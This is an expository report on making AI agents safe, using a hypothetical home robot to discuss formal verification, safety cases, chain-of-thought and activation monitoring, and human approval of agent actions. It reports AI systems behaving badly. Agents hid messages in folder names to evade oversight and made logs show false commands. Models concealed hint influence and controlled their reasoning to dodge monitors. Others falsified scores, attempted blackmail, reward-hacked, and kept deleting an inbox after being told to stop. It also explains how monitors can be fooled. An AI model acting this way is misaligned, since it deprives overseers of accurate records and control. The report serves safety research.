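Ordinary contracts are also brittle, because they guarantee nothing if an assumption is even slightly false. Bensalem and colleagues want contracts in which a small violation weakens the guarantee only slightly. This is straightforward for a speed limit, since 0.55 metres per second is close to 0.5. For plans written in language, it would require a measure of how far apart two plans are in meaning, and nobody has a suitable one. Counting the words that differ would not work, since "stop the bath" and "stop the bus" differ by one word but mean different things.

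The contracts also cover only one agent working for one person. If Jeeves takes advice from a shop's agent, the user layer's guarantee doesn't cover that advice. And the contracts don't require the robot to be useful. As Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge, a layer that blocked every action could be certified as safe.

### When the layers exchange English

To join two contracts, a verifier has to know what the messages between the components mean. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) recommends typed messages, which have fixed fields with a limited set of allowed values. A movement order might contain a room from a list, a speed below 0.5 metres per second and an expiry time. Software can reject any order with a missing field or a value that isn't allowed. In Nowaczyk's main example, an agent diagnoses faults in electric service vehicles. A language model suggests what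 to do, and ordinary software checks the suggestion and tries it in a simulation before sending any command to the vehicle. If a check fails, the agent does nothing and alerts a person.

ACE's layers communicate in English instead. Suppose layer 2 writes, "The owner would like things to wind down." Layer 3 might pass this on as an instruction to finish the room first or to stop immediately. Verifying this hand-off would require a formal statement of what the sentence means and a proof that the next language model always interprets it that way. At present, the designers can only measure how often each layer correctly interprets messages from the one above. If each of ACE's five hand-offs independently preserves an order to halt 99% of the time, the order reaches the last layer intact in about 95% of cases.

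The designers could send a typed command to the next layer together with an English explanation for people. A verifier could then check how the software handles the commands. But ACE's claim to be interpretable depends on English messages driving the agent. If the commands drive it instead, a false explanation would not affect what the robot does, so nobody would notice the error from its behaviour. Typed messages can also be false. For example, perception can send a well-formed report that there is no stop request while the owner is shouting at the robot to stop.

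### What it costs to verify real software

The best-known example of full verification is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, whereas designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. Each line of code therefore required 23 lines of proof and about half a working day. The researchers expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take only about six person-years.

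The proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later research removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled machine code itself.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested what such a kernel could do for a larger machine in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers installed seL4 on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. One compartment of its mission computer ran unverified camera software. A team of professional attackers, given full control of that compartment, couldn't break out of it to reach the rest of the system.

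The helicopter as a whole remained unverified, but the kernel made the unverified part less dangerous by confining it. The same approach would suit Jeeves. The language model could run in one compartment and the stop monitor in another. The kernel proof would then show that the model can't overwrite the monitor, however large the model is.

Isolation doesn't make the permitted connections safe, however. Lu and Bengio describe how OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but could all use a service called Artifactory to install software packages. From May, they left notes there for one another. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents started writing messages in folder names. A verified kernel would have allowed this, because the agents were meant to have access to the service. The designers would also have needed a specification of what could pass through the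 service.

AI systems are making proofs easier to produce, at least for small programs. A proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof) can verify the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs of correctness. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language that automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that usually needs more detailed arguments. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

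Language models have improved since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now. But most of the tasks involved short programs, and success on them doesn't show that a language model could produce 200,000 lines of connected proof. For Jeeves, verifying the part that takes little work may be enough. A stop monitor can be a short program, and a language model could plausibly write much of its proof. People would still have to check the specification, because a language model that can write both the specification and the proof might choose a specification that is easy to satisfy.

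### Guarantees about the world

The kernel proof covers software, but the owner cares about what happens in the house. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proofs to these consequences. Their approach needs three things:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings;
2. a specification of which effects are acceptable;
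3. a verifier, which produces a proof that the agent meets the specification according to the world model.

For Jeeves, the world model would describe how people, furniture and hot pans behave. The specification might limit the probability that anyone gets burned, and the verifier would have to prove that the robot's plans stay within that limit. By contrast, Dennis and colleagues prove only that an agent decides correctly given its beliefs.

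The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach and designed by Dalrymple. The programme originally planned to focus on well-defined engineering problems that already have good mathematical models, such as balancing an electricity grid.

Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible for much else. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model or measure the physical world in enough detail to extend strong guarantees to it. Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to predict what a new chemical will do in a particular person's body. Jeeves's world model would have to cover wet floors, frail relatives and guests with allergies, and predict how the owner reacts when the robot says it is nearly finished.

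*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) defends the approach partly by arguing that a world model can be useful without being complete, as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, engineers could assume only that people in the house move at no more than 2 metres per second. If Jeeves travels at 0.5 metres per second and needs half a second to stop, a person can come at most 1 metre closer in that time and Jeeves can move at most 0.25 metres. If it starts braking whenever someone comes within 1.25 metres, it will never run into anyone while moving. This holds whatever people are thinking, provided the sensors and brakes work.

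This caution would prevent Jeeves from ever handing anyone a cup of tea. For narrow physical risks, engineers can often choose a less restrictive rule, such as a limit on the arm's force. The critics' case is much stronger for social harms. Nobody knows the maximum effect of a misleading remark, so a cautious world model would have to allow for almost any effect, and the verifier would reject nearly everything the robot might say. "Reduce suffering", the first imperative in ACE's constitution, would be even harder to specify.

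### Safety cases

A safety case makes a weaker claim and can use more kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for Jeeves might claim that the robot stops within two seconds at least 999 times out of 1,000 in an ordinary home. The evidence could include a proof about the monitor, the proof about the kernel, 3,000 trials of the speech software without a failure, and an inspection of the power switch. Engineers would explain how the evidence together supports the claim, and a reviewer would look for gaps.

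People judge the links between the pieces of evidence in a safety case, so a missing assumption can go unnoticed. But the case can include parts of the robot that no formal model describes well, such as the microphone.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted even though it could cause one. Formal verification currently helps most with arguments about control, because a proof about Jeeves's monitor holds whatever the language model does.

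*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers companies that develop the most capable AI systems, but not firms that build products on top of them. A company that bought a language model and put it in a robot would therefore need to make its own safety argument about the robot's microphones, its motors and its presence in bathrooms.

In September 2026, Lu and Bengio proposed an architecture that could supply evidence for such arguments. A scaffold makes plans and proposes actions, while a harness controls the agent's tools and permissions. Before an important action, other components check who authorised it, what it targets and what it is likely to cause. The harness can then allow the action, restrict it, ask for a new plan, refer it to a person or switch to a safe alternative. The system also records what happened so investigators can later find out which safeguards worked.

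One of the checks comes from Scientist AI, an approach to building a model that predicts consequences without pursuing goals. Its developers would train it to estimate what the evidence supports and wouldn't reward it for the effects of its predictions. If the agent proposed installing a software update, the predictor would estimate the chance that the update fixes a fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. It might be less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent than a second copy of the agent's language model would be. But Lu and Bengio present a design without test results, and they describe the controls around the predictor as only "partially independent". The predictor's estimates would also be much weaker guarantees than the proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

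In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, which makes them hard to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

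The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor the models. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines include attacking the isolated test environments to find weaknesses and storing records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The second measure protects the assumption that the records are accurate, on which the rest of the case depends. Lu and Bengio report that some agents in the July incident had found ways to make the record show a different command from the one they had run.

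According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The "go" messages in Jeeves work similarly, since a missing message also leads to a stop.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the proposals would be enough but thought that implementing them fully would be a great improvement. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

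The same announcement included a stop command. IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of the order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to build their own. Jeeves needs this arrangement, with the stop command outside the part of the system it has to stop. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. OpenAI had noticed agents communicating without permission in May, but Lu and Bengio report that it didn't begin a broader investigation until 19 July.

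## Monitoring the agent's internal signals

A stop command helps only if someone notices in time that the agent needs stopping. A runtime monitor shows what Jeeves is about to do, but an action can be harmless or alarming depending on the reason for it. Jeeves might open the father's medicine cupboard to fetch his tablets or to hide the record of his doses. An internal-state monitor reads signals from inside the agent for evidence of the reason.

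| Signal | What the software records | How people build a detector | What must hold for the reading to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between layers | The text or commands that each layer sends | Fixed rules, or a language model that reads the messages | The messages include the real reasons and leave out nothing important |
| Written reasoning | The text a language model writes for itself before it answers | Usually a second language model, with instructions on what to flag | The reasoning that matters gets written down, in words with their usual meaning |
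| Neural activations | The numbers the network computes for each token | A formula fitted to labelled examples or derived from the network | The same pattern of numbers has the same meaning in new situations |

Messages are the easiest signal to collect, since the layers already exchange them, and Shapiro and colleagues rely on them for ACE's top layer. But a layer sends its message after its language model has finished reasoning, and the message may omit an important part of that reasoning. Experiments on written reasoning give some idea of how often this happens.

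### Does written reasoning give the real cause?

Recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning gives the real cause of an answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

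*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises several studies from 2025. In one, Cornish and Rogers gave the model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. It mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, so testing it only with harmful hints would have made its reasoning seem far more complete than it was. Feng and colleagues found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the study used only one kind of hint.

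Young's own experiment tested 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was 35.5% for appeals to consistency and 53.9% for appeals to an authority's opinion.

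These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same cases using three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about an authority's opinion, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared models' reasoning with their final answer text in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer.

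| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In a layered agent, the answer corresponds to the message that a layer passes on. A monitor that read only the answers would have found no trace of the hint in about two thirds of the cases. If it had also read the reasoning, it would have found no trace in 11.8%. That figure probably understates hidden influence, because the study searched for keywords, and a model can repeat the professor's remark while describing the question without ever writing that the remark determined its choice.

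### Reasoning can be useful without being faithful

A monitor can detect a problem without a complete explanation. Suppose Jeeves writes that it is skipping the bedroom to save power, which is false, and adds that the owner is unlikely to check. The explanation is unfaithful, but the remark about the owner is enough to raise an alarm. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can detect a particular behaviour from the reasoning.

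In 2025, Guan and colleagues designed a set of monitorability tests that other researchers now use widely. Some tests change the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others measure whether the monitor can identify the steps that led to a correct solution, or predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

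A common score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines, multiplies two rates:

score = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears none of the good cases.

A model given a hint might have reached the same answer without it, so *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adjusts the monitor's score. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of runs without a hint and 80% with it. Then at least 30 of every 80 successes with the hint, or 37.5%, are due to it. If the monitor attributes 30% of those successes to the hint, its score is 0.30/0.375 = 0.8. The score is capped at 1 and doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would score 1.

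### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write down incriminating information.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the tests by Guan and colleagues, which OpenAI ran with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. At most lengths of reasoning, the monitor did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's. It also generally did worse with Astra than with Sol when it could read everything, including the actions, but it did better with Astra when it saw only actions and final outputs.

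Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. With longer reasoning, the gap mostly closed except in a few tests. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote what looked like an independent argument in its reasoning. In impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a restriction, whereas Astra often described the same trick as ordinary code organisation.

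Astra can also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. It complied in 60.9% of cases where the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly, so a monitor would have read text unrelated to the answer.

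Control over the reasoning doesn't always reduce monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of instruction and test. With Astra, however, both measures got worse.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control improved. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that changes to the architecture weren't responsible. The improvement coincided with a greater ability to solve tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the tasks Astra can do this way may have become about ten times longer.

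OpenAI's Astra model uses looped transformers, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). These run the same layers several times, so they do more of their computation before producing any text. The architecture worried some outside experts, who were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

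OpenAI stresses that its evidence of monitor evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade. But the general decline also appeared in tests without such instructions.

It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Fewer flags could mean better behaviour or behaviour that is harder to detect. Better behaviour probably explains at least part of the difference, because the serious category includes acts such as deleting stored data without permission, which a monitor can see in the agent's actions.

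Even explicit reasoning about a rule isn't evidence that the model will follow it. When AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, Astra considered the limits of the task in its reasoning in every run of one subset, but still often attacked targets outside those limits.

### A linear probe

A monitor can also skip the text and read the activations. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

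flag if *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ > *t*

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations at one point in the network, which number in the thousands for a large model. The weights come from examples that people have labelled, such as honest and deceptive statements.

One easy way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations for honest statements from the average for deceptive ones. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (1, 4) for honest statements and (3, 4) for deceptive ones. The weights are then 2 and 0. The midpoint between the averages, (2, 4), scores 4, which serves as the threshold. A new statement with activations (2.8, 1) scores 5.6, so the probe flags it.

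This takes almost no computing and doesn't depend on what the model writes. But the probe learns whatever distinguishes the lies from the honest statements in its examples. If most of the lies are about money and most of the honest statements are about the weather, it may learn to detect mentions of money. It would do well on further examples from the same collection, but it would flag an honest remark about the plumber's bill and miss Jeeves's false claim to be nearly finished. Developers therefore need to test a probe on subjects and kinds of deception that its examples didn't include, because high accuracy without such tests is little evidence of how the probe would work in a house.

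A probe's score also shows only a correlation. The network may contain information about whether a statement is true without using it to decide what to say.

### Reading words from the activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no labelled examples of lies. It translates activations in the middle of a network into words the model is disposed to say, now or later.

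To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer, *a*, affects the activations at the last layer. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. The network already has its own table, *W*, which converts its last activations into a score for every token. The lens combines the two:

word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *a*))

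The functions norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This change in the answer is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the model used the pattern to reach its answer.

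Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of misbehaviour in Anthropic's Claude models. While Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score, the lens showed the word "manipulation". They then gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. In the lens's output, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly at the start of the model's responses, but they rarely did so for a version without the training that led to cheating. On requests that didn't involve code, the lens showed no such signs in either version.

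In another case, developers had trained a model to please biased graders and hide that goal. The word "reward" or "bias" appeared in readings of its internal signals even when it was asked unrelated questions, but never appeared in the comparison model's readings.

The lens can also reveal when a test is misleading. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario designed to elicit it, but the lens readings included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and similar patterns, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

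The main difficulty for a monitor is that the lens lists words without showing how they relate. "Fake" appeared both when Opus 4.6 was inventing a software bug and when Opus 4.5 recognised that someone had given it fabricated search results. A monitor that raised an alarm at "fake" would not distinguish a model trying to deceive from a model detecting deception.

The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, the model named the wrong language but kept writing fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that misbehaviour might bypass the patterns in the same way if the model is practised enough at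 it.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has reproduced some of the findings on a model with public parameters, in a commentary that Anthropic invited. But these case studies don't give the rates of missed and false alarms in everyday use, which an operator would most need to know. A manufacturer that rents access to a language model over the Internet usually can't read the model's activations.

### The base-rate problem

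Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions while raising false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are not. The monitor raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Its score on monitorability tests would still be 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, which looks excellent.

In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

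*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same monitor can therefore be reliable for one agent and nearly useless for another. OpenAI reports tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. The table applies the example monitor to both models.

| Share of harmful cases | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are right |
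|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (Sol) | 342,000 | 6,400 | 98% |
| 0.17% (Astra) | 1,615 | 9,983 | 14% |
| 0.01% (the example above) | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If Jeeves takes 1,000 actions a day, its owner will get about ten false alarms a day and a real one every ten or eleven days. Someone has to answer them all and will probably soon stop taking them seriously.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. Real monitors can come closer to this than the example suggests. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of Astra's simulated tasks, so even if all 34 flags were wrong, its false-alarm rate would be about 0.063%. If one task in 10,000 were harmful and a monitor with that rate caught 95% of the harmful tasks, about 13% of its alarms would be right. Outside artificial tests, the monitor's top category, for actions that form part of a broader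 harmful plan, has produced only false positives.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the monitor does after an alarm. A rate of 1% may be acceptable if Jeeves only pauses for two seconds while a slower program checks the plan, but the robot would be useless if the monitor cut its power once every hundred actions.

### Why detection rates are not proofs

A proof about the stop monitor covers every output the language model could produce, but a detection rate of 95% describes only the cases that someone tested. Harmful cases are rare, so they are hard to collect. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, developers would have to label about a million real actions to find 100 harmful ones. If a monitor caught 95 of those, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%.

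Developers therefore write artificial cases, but these may not resemble real ones, and models increasingly detect the difference. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% for the real conversations the tasks were based on.

The labels can also be wrong. In one of the monitorability tests, Astra had to get permission before certain actions. OpenAI's staff read the cases that the monitor had apparently missed and found that in most of them, the monitor and the program that supplied the labels used different interpretations of the rule.

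### Training against the monitor

Developers may be tempted to punish the model during training whenever a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose Jeeves earns 8 points for cleaning a room and 10 for convincingly pretending to have cleaned it, but loses 5 if its written reasoning mentions pretending.

| What Jeeves does | Points |
|---|---|
| Cleans the room | 8 |
| Pretends, and writes about it | 10 − 5 = 5 |
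| Pretends, and writes nothing about it | 10 |

Once the model has tried pretending to clean without setting off the alarms, training that rewards points will favour this behaviour. The alarms that would have alerted the developers will stop, but the room will still be dirty.

A probe has the same weakness. It measures only one of the many possible weighted sums of a model's thousands of activations, so training can lower that sum without changing the behaviour. Choosing among finished models has a similar effect. If a company discards every version that the monitor flags, it keeps the honest ones along with any whose dishonesty the monitor can't detect. It is safer to keep at least one monitor out of training and selection, and use it only to check the result.

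Training can also change the signals when developers don't intend it to. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is confident that it didn't grade the reasoning to any significant extent. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should write if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens readings without any interruption, and the model's dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the new patterns raised the score to 0.22, so the change in the readings reflected a change in behaviour. Developers can't assume that the two will match in other cases, so they need to remeasure a monitor's error rates after every round of training.

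### When the monitor has the same faults

If one language model runs both ACE's top layer and the layers below it, the top layer may share the lower layers' faults and miss their mistakes. Shared faults also make false alarms harder to filter out. In the example with a million actions, a second monitor with the same error rates could recheck all 10,094 alarms. If its errors were independent, it would confirm about 90 of the true alarms and only 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be right. But if it were a similar language model that repeated 80% of the first one's false alarms, about 8,000 false alarms would remain, and only about 1% of the remaining alarms would be right.

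OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra in its monitorability tests. Two models from one company probably share much of their training, so an argument that misleads one may also mislead the other.

Monitoring activations avoids some of these shared mistakes, because a probe doesn't rely on the agent's explanations, which can be misleading. But it still depends on the agent's own network. Suppose the owner says "leave it", meaning that Jeeves should stop, and the language model takes this as permission to carry on. Its messages, reasoning and activations will all indicate that it is doing what the owner wants, so the monitor will find no sign of disobedience.

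## What human oversight adds and where it fails

When Jeeves takes "leave it" as permission to carry on, its owner can notice the mistake immediately, knowing what the words meant. But people also have to respond to approval requests from the monitors and alarms from the detectors, and recent measurements suggest that they often do this badly.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors the effect. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, as well as an intervention that still works in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible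 for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### Four jobs

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, sometimes watched it work, and reviewed the results. Many agents also ask for permission before single actions. If setting limits and planning both count as specification, an overseer has four jobs: specifying the work, approving single actions, watching the agent, and reviewing the results.

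| Job | Information needed | Time available | Authority needed | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the specification | What the agent can do and what could go wrong | Hours or days before the task | To forbid actions and set limits | Software that enforces the rules |
| Approving a single action | What the action will do | Seconds or minutes, while the agent waits | To refuse | A gate that the agent can't go round |
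| Watching and interrupting | What the agent is doing now | Less time than the harm takes | To stop the agent without asking anyone | A switch outside the agent |
| Reviewing afterwards | Complete and accurate records | Until the harm spreads or happens again | To suspend the agent and change its rules | Backups and a way to repair the damage |

Human oversight involves several jobs, and being good at one doesn't make up for lacking what another requires. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. She was watching, understood the problem and had every right to intervene, but she had no working way to stop the agent. Her instruction was only text for a language model to interpret,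 and no software enforced it.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure suggests but doesn't prove automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%.

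Researchers can measure how carefully people review requests only by including one they should refuse. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

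An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. People refused only six of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have refused about 16. Adding a human reviewer behind the checker would therefore have raised the share of commands caught to only 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support making the checker the default in its product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, although they knew they were being evaluated. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a comment also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests wear people out, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, especially about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

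Yan found more caution among people who don't work in software. In one part of the experiment, 34 participants supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel, approving or refusing each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants approved these in 96 of 238 cases (40%).

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. The sessions were short and the requests described each action in plain language, which may partly explain why these participants refused more often than Anthropic's testers.

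Many real requests are harder to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give them enough information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and the request shows only its name.

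### What developers report about themselves

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer may therefore review the code carefully but pay little attention to the commands the agent ran while writing it.

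Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

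A second survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers, so the rates among all developers could be quite different.

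### What this means for the proofs

The corrigibility proofs assume that the owner always stops a harmful action. In the earlier example of the old newspapers, waiting for an owner who never makes mistakes was worth 6 points to Jeeves, and acting at once was worth 1.2. Suppose instead that the owner approves every good action but refuses a bad one only 13.6% of the time, like Anthropic's testers. Waiting is then worth:

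0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 12 = 1.85

At the 5% refusal rate for long sessions, asking is worth 1.44. This is still slightly better than acting at once, but the owner's inattention has removed most of the benefit. Newspapers are easier to judge than computer commands, so a real owner might do much better. Designers would have to measure how attentive owners are, because the proof does not guarantee it.

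They could use Anthropic's method and occasionally include a harmless test request that the owner ought to refuse. If owners refused 100 out of 100 independent test requests, the rule of 3/*n* would suggest a miss rate below about 3%. That estimate would apply only to dangers that resemble the tests, and owners who expected tests might pay more attention than usual.

### Watching and interrupting

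People can stay in control of an agent by interrupting it when necessary, without approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

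Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but they may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Most interruptions were not about safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by cause, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% and found the agent slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons.

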